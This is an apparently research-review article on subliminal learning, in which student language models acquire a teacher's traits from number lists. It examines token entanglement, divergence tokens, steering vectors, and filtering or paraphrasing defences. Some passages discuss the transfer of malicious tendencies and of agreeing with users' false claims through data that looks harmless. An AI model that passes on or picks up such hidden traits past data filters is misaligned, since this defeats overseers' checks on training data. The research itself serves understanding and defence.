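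Besides how well teacher and student match, transfer depends on the individual models, since some versions of a model are evidently better at passing on a preference and others at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 stages of a single model's pretraining. Training on numbers from the 85,000-step teacher produced a stronger preference in later versions of the model than in the 85,000-step version itself. The group then fitted a formula that multiplies a score for the teacher's stage by a score for the student's, with a correction for how close the stages are. Across 13 such sets of pairings, the formula explained 90–97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit.

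## Do entangled tokens carry the trait?

If most of the signal is specific to one model, it may come from accidental links between that model's tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed this explanation of the number experiment in a blog post and later presented it at a 2025 workshop. Their best-known pair of entangled tokens, whose probabilities rise together, is "owl" and 087. The hypothesis connects them in four steps:

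1. The instruction to love owls makes the teacher give "owl" more probability, even while it writes numbers.
2. Because the two tokens are entangled, the probability of 087 rises as well.
3. The teacher therefore writes 087 more often than an ordinary model would.
4. Training on these lists raises the probability of 087 in the student, and "owl" rises with it.

### The softmax bottleneck

Zur and colleagues trace entanglement to the output layer. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the activations of the last hidden layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 of these activations. At most 4,096 such vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the model cannot adjust every token's logit independently. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

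Suppose a model has only two activations and three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "owl", (0.6, 0.8) for 087 and (0, 1) for 123. If the instruction shifts the activations by (1, 0), the three logits rise by 1, 0.6 and 0. This multiplies the tokens' unnormalized probabilities by 2.72, 1.82 and 1. If the teacher is writing numbers and was equally likely to choose 087 or 123 before the instruction, it now chooses 087 about 65% of the time.

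A student that starts at 50% has to close a gap of 0.15. If training could adjust its activations directly, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would move them toward the vector for 087 and away from the vector for 123, by 0.15 × (0.6, −0.2), or about (0.09, −0.03). This would raise the logit of 087 by 0.03 and that of "owl" by 0.09, although "owl" never appears in the data. The output vectors stay fixed, as in most number experiments.

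The overlaps in this example are large because there are only two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If a shift along the "owl" vector raised that token's logit by 10, the logit of a typical number would change by only about 0.16. But Llama has 1,110 tokens for numbers of up to three digits, and the logit of the one that overlaps most with "owl" would rise by about 0.5, which would increase its weight by 65%. A number that normally appears 100 times in the data would then appear about 165 times. Accidental overlaps could therefore have a measurable effect on the data, provided that the instruction raises the logit of "owl" this much in the middle of a list of numbers.

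Zur and colleagues looked for entangled numbers by telling a model to love owls, asking for its favourite animal, and picking the numbers with the highest probability as the next token. The logit of "owl" is naturally high when the model answers that question, so this does not test whether the logit also rises while the teacher writes numbers.

### Prompting with a number

The group then tested the link in the other direction, without any training. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl", which had started with a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely tokens. Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

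Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, and training on number lists worked for 7. Both methods worked for some animals, such as cats, and neither worked for others, such as dogs. Zur and colleagues take this as a sign that entanglement drives both effects. However, even unrelated methods with these success rates would both work for about four or five animals by chance, so a few shared examples are weak evidence.

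Chauhan and Shah repeated the prompting test on 56 animals in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Compared with an empty prompt, the best number prompt raised the animal's probability for 52 of them, and raised it more than tenfold for 35. Choosing the best of several numbers makes success easier, and an empty prompt is a weak control because the words "you love" might favour some animals whatever number follows. They also give a more conservative count of 41 animals, based on the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. A ratio above 1 always means a positive difference, so the two counts must also differ in how they combine results across numbers.

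Some numbers also have real-world associations with animals. Plate 121 of John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, for example, shows snowy owls, and a model could have learned the connection from text. Prompting alone cannot show whether a model learned an association this way or whether it is an accident of the output vectors.

### Do output vectors explain the link?

If the output vectors caused the effect, numbers whose vectors are more similar to an animal's should promote that animal more. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested this with 18 animals and all 1,110 of Llama's number tokens. For each animal, it measured the correlation between the similarity of the number's and animal's vectors and the animal's log-probability after a prompt telling the model to love that number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1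 and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so similarity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one.

Entanglement is also supposed to work in both directions. If a number becomes more likely when the model loves owls, owls should become more likely when the model loves that number. Velmurugan found a correlation between the two directions of 0.109 in the smaller Llama, 0.085 in the larger one, and about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models.

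Qwen models are a particular problem for the hypothesis because they split numbers into single digits. In Qwen2.5, the model behind most number experiments, 087 is three tokens and has no output vector of its own. The model could still link an animal to a digit or to a sequence of digits, but this is no longer a link between two tokens. (Measuring it is also harder. When Velmurugan averaged log-probabilities per digit and pooled numbers of different lengths, a positive correlation appeared in both Qwen3 models, but it came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.)

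Chauhan and Shah provide further evidence that output vectors are not enough. They compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with its base model. The models' output vectors had a correlation of 0.979, yet number prompts made 18 of 20 animals more likely to be named by the instruction-trained model and only 1 of 20 by the base model. A base model may not treat "you love 087" as an instruction, so this result is stronger evidence about prompting than about training. Tang and colleagues got strong transfer from number lists in base models, which suggests that training on numbers can pass on a preference even when number prompts have little effect.

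The effect of a number prompt seems to arise well before the output layer, at least in large models. Velmurugan ran two sizes of Llama on two number prompts, copied the activations at the answer position from one run into the other, and checked which prompt the final animal scores followed. Halfway through the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores depended mostly on the copied activations, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 means complete control. At the same relative depth in the smaller model, the coefficient was 0.04. Training results are also evidence against an explanation based on the output vectors. Hu and colleagues found that training only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens entering the model, strengthened subliminal learning more than training only the output vectors.

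An informal replication on an online forum raises a more basic doubt. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's output vectors to the activations at every layer, to study ten animals and the five numbers most entangled with each in Llama 3.2 1B. The trait instruction's effect on the animal's logit grew steadily through the layers, while its effect on the numbers' logits grew only about a sixth as fast.

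The author also noticed that the instruction shifted the logits of all the numbers together. For peacocks, nearly every number's logit rose by about 9, whereas for octopuses even the most "entangled" number's logit fell by 0.06. Adding 9 to every number's logit doesn't change which number the teacher writes, so a number could look strongly entangled with "peacock" without appearing any more often in the data. The author did this work in one night on a small model and trained no students, but it shows that a number's gain should be measured relative to other numbers.

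### Single numbers or sequences?

Zur and colleagues found signs of entangled numbers in real training data. They took the lists from the original experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and counted how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared in its own lists and in other animals' lists. For most animals, the numbers were more common in their own lists, and the difference was large enough to identify the animal. The method failed for some animals, such as elephants.

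A difference in how often numbers occur might accompany the trait without carrying it. Shuffling the numbers tests this because it changes their order but not their frequency. If extra copies of 087 carried the preference, shuffling should barely reduce transfer. Tang and colleagues recount that Cloud and colleagues moved whole numbers between a teacher's replies and found that transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and that Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Transfer also fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues rearranged numbers only within each reply, which keeps every number with its original request. In these models, most of the signal evidently lies in the order of the numbers.

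Tang and colleagues got a different result with small base models. They recorded the first number in each of a teacher's 10,000 replies, then generated artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Each draw was independent of the request and of the numbers before it. In three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, the artificial lists produced 40–92% as much transfer as the teacher's real lists, across four traits. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they produced only 5–36% as much transfer of a preference for elephants.

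Number frequencies can therefore carry much of a trait in some models. Tang and colleagues repeated the test at different stages of Pythia's pretraining. At two late stages, the artificial lists transferred a preference for dogs about as well as the real ones did. At the end of pretraining, they transferred 62% as much as the real ones. This share depended mainly on the teacher's stage and very little on the student's. This would make sense if some teachers express a preference mostly by changing how often they use each number, and others by changing the order of the numbers.

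Even in Pythia, this result supports only part of the entanglement hypothesis. It shows that a student can acquire a preference from the frequencies of single numbers, but not that the numbers responsible are those whose output vectors resemble the animal's. A better test would restore the most entangled numbers to their normal frequencies and keep the teacher's frequencies for the rest. If entanglement carries the trait, this should reduce transfer much more than doing the same to randomly chosen numbers.

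### Removing unlikely tokens

Zur and colleagues expected the teacher to produce entangled tokens rarely, since a number such as 087 starts with a low probability. The trait would then enter the data through many unlikely tokens. To test this, they had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for owls write lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%. The students' success rate fell from 60% to about 28%, and Zur and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens explain only part of the effect.

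Other experiments removed unlikely tokens by having the teacher always choose its most likely token. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best under these conditions, while a preference for eagles transferred better when the teacher's choices were more random. Velmurugan reports that Schrodi and colleagues also concluded that transfer requires neither leakage through unlikely tokens nor entanglement across the whole vocabulary.

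These results rule out unlikely tokens as a necessary carrier, but they don't completely rule out entanglement. If 123 is barely ahead of 087, a tiny rise in the logit of 087 makes the teacher output 087 instead. The student then trains on a different number, although neither number was unlikely. Tokens at such positions are divergence tokens, and they could in principle carry a small bias produced by entanglement.

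### Overlap inside the network

The blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* looks for the accidental overlap in the model's internal features. If superposition gives unrelated features overlapping directions, features for certain numbers might partly activate features for liking an animal, regardless of how similar the tokens' output vectors are. This would also explain why preferences for some animals transfer better than others, because their features would happen to overlap more with those for numbers.

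The author tested this in Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. The teachers were copies of the model fine-tuned to like one of five animals, and the controls were number lists from the original model. In an early layer, a teacher's list activated on average about 31 features significantly more than control lists did, and 1.7 features that no control list activated. About 90% of the teachers' lists shared at least one of these features with the name of the target animal.

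However, most of the features concerned numbers, and animal features made up only a slightly larger share than in the control lists. A direction calculated from the number lists also didn't resemble the direction for liking the animal. The author concludes that the lists carry a fingerprint of overlapping features rather than directly activating the idea of the animal.

Damage to the teacher from fine-tuning is another possible explanation. The dog-loving teacher lost more than 10 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and its lists activated 4.8 new features on average, compared with 0.4 for the otter-loving teacher's lists. A damaged model might write unusual lists that activate new features even without a preference for dogs. Comparing these lists with lists from a teacher fine-tuned on something unrelated to animals would show how much of the difference comes from the trait.

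The author also found transfer in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma 2 2B, and took this as a hint that superposition, and therefore subliminal learning, increases with scale. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in models with 160 million parameters, so such a simple rule is unlikely.

### When entanglement does carry a trait

The best evidence for entanglement comes from an experiment in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities instead of learning from number lists. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned Pythia-410M to favour a single token, such as "seven" or "owl". A second copy of Pythia, the student, then learned to match this teacher's probabilities after strings of random tokens. Madl excluded the favoured token from both models' probabilities when comparing them, so the training loss did not reward the student for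 producing it. The student's probability of producing the token in ordinary contexts still rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5.

The tokens that rose most along with "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six". When Madl made the favoured token's output vector perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours, the token's probability fell below 0.001. The student could still learn the token when Madl included it in the loss, and the change did not affect the student's predictions on ordinary text. Making the vector perpendicular to the same number of random directions had no effect.

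This edit also shortens the token's output vector, which might lower its probability for a different reason, so Madl tried two interventions that did not edit the vector. Removing the 5, 20 or 100 closest neighbours from the loss reduced the favoured token's probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 respectively, while removing random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. Madl also trained students without a biased teacher by raising the target probabilities of the neighbours. This raised the missing token's probability to as much as 0.13, whereas raising the target probabilities of random tokens left it almost unchanged.

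Madl also showed that entanglement can predict the size of the effect. Because the favoured token plays no part in the loss, its output vector doesn't affect how the rest of the student changes. Madl could therefore train one student and then test 27 different output vectors for the token. Vectors that did not overlap with the neighbours gave no leakage. For the others, the token's logit rose more when the overlap Madl had set beforehand was greater, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The token's probability did not follow this pattern at the highest overlaps, because a token whose vector is almost identical to its neighbours' competes with them for probability.

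The effect does not depend on unlikely tokens either. When students were trained on only the teacher's most likely token at each position, the favoured token still reached an average of 0.51, compared with 0.55 when they were trained on full probabilities. Entanglement could therefore persist despite the filter that Zur and colleagues proposed as a defence.

Still, these links differ from the one between "owl" and 087 because they connect tokens with related meanings. The neighbours of "seven" are other number words, and those of "owl" include "eagle" and different spellings of "owl". The filter in a number experiment would delete most of these tokens. Madl's results also hold for students that start from other models. A student built from RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which has the same tokenizer as Pythia but a separate pretraining run, reached an average of 0.58. Different models learn to place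 "seven" near "eight", so the link exists in all of them. There is no reason to expect an accidental link between "owl" and 087 to recur in another model, and transfer through number lists is much weaker between different models.

Madl also ran a version with number lists, in which the teacher had a favourite digit. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017 even though it was removed from the loss, and editing its output vector again removed the effect. But 36 of the digit's 40 closest neighbours were other number tokens, so the data contained many tokens related to the trait. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main carrier of preferences, and suggests that divergence tokens may matter more.

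Entanglement is even less likely to explain more complex behaviour. Madl trained a version of Gemma to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. A student trained to match its probabilities, with words such as "yes" and "wrong" removed, acquired 63% of this tendency. Removing the neighbours of those words as well reduced this figure only to 59%.

Entanglement may influence which traits transfer best even if something else carries them. Velmurugan compared published student results for 16 animals, each from a single training run, with how well output-vector similarity had predicted the effects of number prompts for each animal. The rank correlation of 0.56 was suggestive but not significant after correcting for testing several measures. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a clearer case in Qwen2.5-7B, where the trait was a preference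 for certain letters. The geometry of the output vectors predicted which letter preferences transferred most strongly, but excluding divergence tokens from training reduced the effect to a quarter of its size, which was within the range of noise.

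## Do rare divergence tokens carry the trait?

If entangled tokens are not the main carrier, number lists must convey the trait in some other way. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), trace it to a small share of the tokens. A teacher's full probabilities contain far more information than its text. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, a student trained on them even learned memorised answers that were missing from its training examples, so it is no surprise that they can also transmit a preference. But in the number experiment the student sees only the one token the teacher wrote at each position, and Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues wanted to explain why the trait still transfers.

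Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transfers when the teacher always writes its most likely token (greedy decoding). Transfer therefore does not depend on the text revealing the teacher's probabilities through how often each token appears. Ordinary sampling does reveal them if there is enough text. If a teacher writes 4 in 52% of cases where the original model would write it in 50%, a big enough sample will show the difference. With greedy decoding, the frequencies no longer reflect the probabilities, because the teacher writes its top choice every time, whether that token has a probability of 52% or 99%.

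### Near-ties

Greedy decoding hides most small differences between teachers but exaggerates a few. Suppose at some point in a list, a teacher that loves cats gives "4" a probability of 52% and "7" a probability of 48%, while a teacher that loves dogs gives the reverse. If the teachers sampled at random, an observer would need about 1,700 draws from this position to tell them apart with 95% accuracy. With greedy decoding, one token is enough, because the cat teacher always writes "4" and the dog teacher "7".

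The student's training signal grows in the same way. If the student gives each digit 50%, matching the cat teacher's full probabilities raises the logit of "4" in proportion to 0.02. Training on the greedy token raises it in proportion to 0.5, 25 times as much. Where both teachers give "4" a probability of 90%, they write the same token, so the text no longer differs between them.

A divergence token is a position where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Suppose the cat teacher wrote a list y in reply to a request x. At position t, the teacher with trait b assigns probabilities to the next token based on x and the part of y before t. Position t is a divergence token if the most likely next token is not the same for every trait b in the comparison.

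The procedure for finding these positions has four steps:

1. The cat teacher writes its lists as usual.
2. The experimenter makes comparison teachers by giving copies of the same model other traits, such as a love of dogs or owls.
3. The experimenter runs each comparison teacher on the cat teacher's lists and records its most likely next token at every position.
4. The experimenter marks the positions where these predictions disagree.

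The comparison teachers make predictions from the cat teacher's text and generate none of the training data. If they generated their own lists, the numbers would soon differ, and later disagreements would partly reflect the different contexts.

The comparison with other traits can also affect which tokens count as divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues describe them more loosely, as positions where the teacher's predictions differ from those of the student or the uninstructed model. Instructions to love cats and to love dogs might both change a 7 to a 4 simply because both mention love. The 4 would distinguish either teacher from the uninstructed model but carry no information about cats.

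About 5–18% of positions are divergence tokens. A random sample of number lists from Liu and colleagues averaged 39 tokens, so a typical list would contain two to seven divergence tokens. It makes sense that they are rare, because a small change in the logits can change the top choice only where two tokens were already nearly tied. Such near-ties often occur at the next digit of an arbitrary number, but almost never at commas and spaces.

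Nief and colleagues found that greedy decoding worked best for cats but not for eagles, and suggest that the difference depends on the teacher's confidence at divergence tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely digit, so it captures a strong preference for one digit but loses any spread of probability over several, which random sampling would reveal. They suggest that digit probabilities might also explain why they saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1. However, Liu and colleagues transferred a preference for owls in that model. Their students averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points across three runs, so a few unsuccessful runs could easily make the model look immune.

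### Training with and without them

Schrodi and colleagues then trained students with each whole list as context but counted only some of its tokens in the loss. The preference still transferred when they counted only the divergence tokens, which were 5–18% of the training targets, but it transferred little or not at all when they counted only the other tokens.

They also found that divergence tokens influence the transfer of misaligned tendencies. The masking result in *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* extends this finding to a trait with no obvious meaning, a preference for certain answer letters.

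When the teacher is greedy, training on only the other tokens is almost guaranteed not to pass on the trait. At each of those positions, the dog teacher would have written the same token as the cat teacher, so the targets can't favour cats over dogs except through differences in the numbers that come before them. The success of training on only the divergence tokens is more informative, because the student might have needed the full lists to learn anything general. Masking is a more demanding test when the teacher samples at random, because the other positions then include some unlikely tokens whose frequencies could carry the trait.

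Some divergence tokens also matter more than others, according to Schrodi and colleagues. This may be related to a result from Nief and colleagues, who repeated the experiment and found that generating a new set of lists changed the student's preference much more than retraining on the same lists with a new random seed. With 10,000 lists there should be at least 20,000 divergence tokens. If all of them mattered equally, the differences between two sets of lists should mostly average out. Perhaps a small fraction of the tokens produces most of the effect.

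Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. For every token in about 7,300 lists from an owl-loving teacher, they compared its log-probability under owl instructions with its average under neutral ones. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences made up 67% of a list's total absolute difference. For lists from a teacher with malicious instructions, the figure was 71%. They present this concentration as the reason divergence tokens are rare.

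The link is weaker than it looks from these percentages. Some concentration is inevitable because the separators between numbers are nearly certain under any instruction. If a list had 25 digit tokens whose differences followed an exponential distribution, and the separators contributed nothing, the top five tokens would account for about half of the total. A large difference is also neither necessary nor sufficient to make a token a divergence token. An instruction that raises a digit's probability from 2% to 4% changes its log-probability by 0.69 but doesn't change the top choice. In the example of the cat and dog teachers, the log-probability of "4" differs by only 0.08, but the top choice changes.

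### A single early layer

Schrodi and colleagues also used divergence tokens to trace specific predictions back through the model. They found that the first animal word in the teacher's instruction has a large effect in the early layers. They then found that training only one early layer of the student was enough to transfer the preference.

Nief and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained students with LoRA as usual, then switched the trained changes on and off in different parts of the network. They could recover the preference by leaving on only the changes to the feed-forward blocks in the first half of the layers. These blocks process one token at a time, and the changes were needed only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They also copied the blocks' outputs into an untrained model with a different system prompt, and that model showed the preference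 too.

A change that affects both digits and animals could plausibly occur in an early layer, because everything that layer adds to the residual stream, the running vector of activations, is available to all later layers. The single-layer result also shows that transfer does not require changing the output layer. However, a student free to change every layer might spread the trait over many of them.

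In the letter-preference experiment, the bias appeared as a direction in the residual stream of late layers. This is consistent with the other results, because training can change an early layer whose effects become a preference for one letter only in much later layers.

### Reworded requests and mixed teachers

Schrodi and colleagues found that just paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress transfer, even when the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. Near-ties would help explain this, because a slightly different request could lead the teacher to pick a different number. The recorded 4 might then follow a paraphrased request that the cat teacher would have answered with 7.

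But rewording can change the most likely digit without removing the signal. Suppose the new wording lowers the logit of "4" relative to "7" by 0.2 for both teachers. The cat teacher then gives "4" a probability of 47%, and the dog teacher gives it 43%. Both predict 7, so the position is no longer a divergence token, but the recorded 4 is still more likely under the cat teacher. If this were the only effect of rewording, much of the signal should survive. Since most of the transfer disappears, the cat instruction probably makes different digits more likely under different wordings. To check this, researchers could compare how well the cat and dog teachers predict the same recorded numbers before and after the requests are reworded.

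Paraphrasing does not block transfer when the student is trained to produce the paraphrases. Blank and colleagues found transfer from datasets of ordinary text that the teacher had paraphrased. The student learns the teacher's new wording, which can contain divergence tokens of its own.

Schrodi and colleagues also mixed data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference, and this usually weakened transfer too. Tokens that are nearly tied in Gemma may not be nearly tied in Qwen, so Gemma's choices could be little more than noise to a Qwen student. This fits Chauhan and Shah's digit-classifier experiment, in which averaging the outputs of several teachers made students less accurate. But if the total amount of data stayed the same, mixing also reduced the number of lists from the student's own base model. Training a student on only that smaller number of Qwen lists would show how much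 of the weakening comes from the Gemma data.

### Do the tokens identify the trait?

A single divergence token is weak evidence of the teacher's trait. A 4 instead of a 7 might fit a teacher that loves cats, bears or wolves, and another token might fit one that loves cats or owls. According to the identification argument, only the true trait fits all the tokens. A student that moves toward the cat preference gets better at predicting all of them, while a student that memorises them has to learn each one separately.

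The argument also explains how greedy text can convey such a faint preference. Each greedy choice shows only which token ranked first. But the instruction changes that choice only where its effect is larger than the existing gap between two tokens, so many choices, at gaps of different sizes, together reveal the direction and strength of the effect.

New lists should therefore transfer the trait better than repeated ones, because they contain new divergence tokens. Feng and colleagues found that they do at higher LoRA ranks.

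A rough calculation suggests that the argument is incomplete. Suppose there are 30 possible animals and each divergence token has a 10% chance of ruling out any given wrong one. After 76 tokens, the chance that any wrong animal remains is below 1%. With two to seven divergence tokens per list, 76 tokens would take fewer than 40 lists, but experiments typically use 10,000.

However, the student could also fit the data by changing its weights in ways that correspond to no preference for any animal. Even low-rank LoRA adjusts millions of numbers across a whole model, so 70,000 divergence tokens would leave a great many possible solutions. The identification argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why training would arrive at the cat preference instead of another solution.

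Chen and colleagues tested a case with far fewer alternatives, because their student could adjust only one added vector of 3,584 entries to match the teacher's. Training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities on 500 number lists recovered the teacher's vector almost completely. Training it on sampled tokens recovered the vector clearly less well, even with tens of thousands of lists. In this setting, a few hundred lists contain enough information to identify the trait, but sampling noise makes it hard to recover.

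The noise gets worse as training goes on. The student first learns the parts of the vector that strongly affect the numbers. It then adjusts parts that barely affect them, where chance patterns in the sample easily outweigh the teacher's signal. With 500 lists of sampled tokens, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each time the group doubled the number of lists, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps.

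This could also explain why new data helps. Fresh samples average out the noise, whereas another pass over the same lists repeats it. Chen and colleagues also found that new replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as replies to new requests, so the student didn't need a wider variety of requests. It is unclear how far the noise explanation applies to the usual experiment, where the student can change in many more ways. It also doesn't directly apply to greedy teachers, which always give the same reply to a given request. If new requests still helped students of a greedy teacher, sampling noise could not be the reason.

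### When another trait fits

Selecting the data can change which trait it conveys. Liu and colleagues took lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher and ranked them by how much better an owl instruction predicted them than instructions for four other animals, including cats, did. They split the ranked lists into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each. Students trained on the top two groups named owls in about 16% of their answers, and those trained on the other four did so in less than 1%. With a Llama model, the rates for the top two groups were 8.7% and 2.9%. This supports the idea that students move toward a trait that fits their data, but the trait that fits best may not be the teacher's.

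Unselected data can also favour the wrong trait. When Zhao and Zhong trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion, the log-probabilities of four shades of red had risen by similar amounts after 50 steps. By the end of training, "red" had risen by 10.89 and "scarlet" by 6.21, but "vermilion" by only 0.16. If further training singled out the teacher's trait, it should have raised "vermilion" more than the other shades.

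Similar traits are probably harder to separate because their teachers' predictions differ less often. Zhao and Zhong measured how each trait changed the teacher's next-token probabilities. Traits that changed them in similar ways tended to transfer more strongly from one to the other, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72 in twelve Qwen experiments. Two teachers with such traits would presumably have fewer divergence tokens between them, which could explain a tie between red and vermilion but not such a large lead for red. Red may lead because the student acquires a general liking for reddish colours and is more likely to express it with the more common word.

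### From a digit to a preference

Blank and colleagues object that divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how the student acquires the trait from it. Masking can establish that a particular 4 matters, but it can't explain why making that 4 more likely also makes the student more likely to answer "cat" to a question about animals. The student could simply learn to write 4 in that context.

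In their own optimizer experiments, only students trained with Adam acquired the preference. Students trained with plain gradient descent were trained on the same divergence tokens, so the tokens are not enough by themselves. What the students learned must also have depended on how training changed their weights.

Blank and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly the cat lists push a model toward the effect of the cat instruction, averaging over whole lists. Researchers might connect the two accounts by calculating this push separately for divergence tokens and for all other tokens. If nearly all of it came from the divergence tokens, that would explain how a choice between two digits can contribute to a general preference for cats.

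## Does the student learn a steering vector?

Many concepts correspond to directions in a language model's activations, and adding a steering vector along one of these directions makes the concept more prominent in the model's output. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the lists. This would explain how a choice between two digits can affect a preference for cats, since the same vector influences both.

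### Measuring the two vectors

Both vectors are average differences between activations. Let h₀(s, x) be the original model's residual stream at some layer when it has system prompt s and number request x, and let h₁(s, x) be the trained student's. The teacher's vector is the average over many requests of

h₀(cat instruction, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x),

and the student's vector is the average of

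h₁(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x).

The first calculation compares one model under two prompts, and the second compares two models under one prompt. Neither involves a question about animals. Blank and colleagues take the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply, when the model has processed the whole request but generated nothing.

They calculate the student's vector at each training checkpoint and average its cosine similarity with the teacher's vector over all layers. This average rose steadily for students of cat-loving teachers and stayed near 0.1 for controls.

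A high cosine could be misleading, because instructions to love different things have similar effects. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of six such instructions, for three animals and three colours, had pairwise cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. A student could therefore match the cat teacher's vector quite well by acquiring only the part that all these instructions share. Blank and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the average over all traits from each vector. Students' vectors still resembled their own teachers' vectors, and their similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

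Amjith and colleagues found a weaker match. The average cosine between student and teacher was 0.63, and students moved 26% of the way along their teachers' vectors. After they subtracted the average for animals or for colours, the cosine was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the other two in the same category. The negative figure is little extra evidence, because three vectors sum to zero once their average is removed, so a match with one forces a mismatch with the others. But all 30 students were closest to their own teacher, compared with about ten expected by chance.

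### Adding and removing the vectors

Two vectors can be similar without either causing the preference. Blank and colleagues therefore ran four tests in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, two on the teacher's vector while it wrote the lists and two on the student's vector at test time:

- They removed the teacher's vector from its activations but left the cat instruction in place. Students trained on the resulting lists acquired almost none of the preference.
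- They took away the instruction and added the vector to the original model instead. Students trained on these lists named cats significantly more often than the original model did.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, with no training at all. The model named cats significantly more often.
- They removed the student's vector from the trained student. This eliminated more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

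In the last test, setting the student's activation along the vector to zero might have disrupted the model, since the original model's activation there isn't zero. Blank and colleagues replaced it with the original model's value. For example, if the original model had a value of 2 along the vector and the student had 5, they changed the 5 to 2 and left all other directions unchanged.

The remaining preference might come from changes that vary with the input, which an average leaves out. It might also come from other layers. In Qwen, the group used the student's vector from layer 10 for the replacement in every layer, but the student's change could point in a different direction by layer 20. In the abstract listed by ICML, Blank and colleagues described subliminal learning as "mediated by a single steering vector", but they have since changed this to "primarily mediated".

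"A single vector" is also a simplification. The four Qwen tests took vectors from layers 10, 20 and 23, used strengths from 0.6 to 3, and applied some vectors to one layer and others to all layers. Searching over these settings makes it easier to find a vector that works, and running the same search on random vectors would show how much easier.

The results held in other settings, including teachers that wrote code or paraphrased text, LoRA ranks from 8 to 64, and a teacher that Blank and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about liking cats. That teacher's students named cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes over the lists. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of this preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. So the vector seems to matter even when the teacher's weights have changed, as the gradient theorem requires.

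Amjith and colleagues tested this independently with Qwen-Image, an image generator that uses Qwen3-VL-8B to read its prompts. When they replaced Qwen3-VL-8B with a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the share of images with cats rose by 5.3 percentage points on prompts that didn't specify an animal. Adding the student's average change in activations to the original model raised it by 7.2 points. Across 160 unrelated images, the average accounted for 44% of the total squared change in activations, but for 81% along the direction that separates pictures of the student's animal from pictures of other animals. An animal student's change therefore varies considerably between inputs, but the part related to its animal is mostly constant.

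Liu and colleagues intervened during training instead, penalizing the student whenever it moved too far either way along the trait direction. The rate of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, which supports the idea that the trait depends on movement along one direction. But they define this direction by the log-probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't test the activation vector itself.

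### How can a vector for cats change numbers?

A vector added at one layer affects every later layer. It raises the logit of "cat" when the question is about animals, and it slightly shifts the logits of the digits when the model is writing a list, in a pattern that depends on that model's weights. Blank and colleagues call the effect on "cat" semantic and the effect on the digits model-specific. The filter can remove the semantic effects from the data, but the model-specific ones remain.

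Suppose one activation controls how much a model favours cats. Raising it by 1 raises the logit of "cat" by 3 relative to other animals, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 20. In a list of numbers, the same change raises the logit of "4" relative to "7" by only 0.1. If the original model chooses 4 over 7 50% of the time, a teacher with this activation raised by 1 does so 52.5% of the time. A student that learns to match the 52.5% by raising the same activation has to raise it by 1, which also multiplies its odds of answering "cat" by about 20.

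The student could match the digits without learning the vector, so the explanation depends on training favouring that solution. The gradient theorem gives a reason to expect this, since its algebra also holds for an added vector. The theorem would also cover prompted teachers, to the extent that the instruction acts like a vector.

LoRA can produce a nearly constant vector even though it trains matrices. It adds a multiple of BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and B and A are the trained matrices. If the inputs at different tokens share a large component, BA can turn it into roughly the same added vector at every token.

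Blank and colleagues also measured how much of the instruction's effect on the numbers the vector captures. The original model's average loss on the teacher's lists was 0.7273 per token. Adding half the teacher's vector in every layer, only at the marker that opens the reply, lowered this to 0.6823. The full instruction lowered the original loss by 0.141, so the vector accounted for about 32% of the instruction's effect. That is a lot for one vector at one position, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained.

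### Vectors without a meaning

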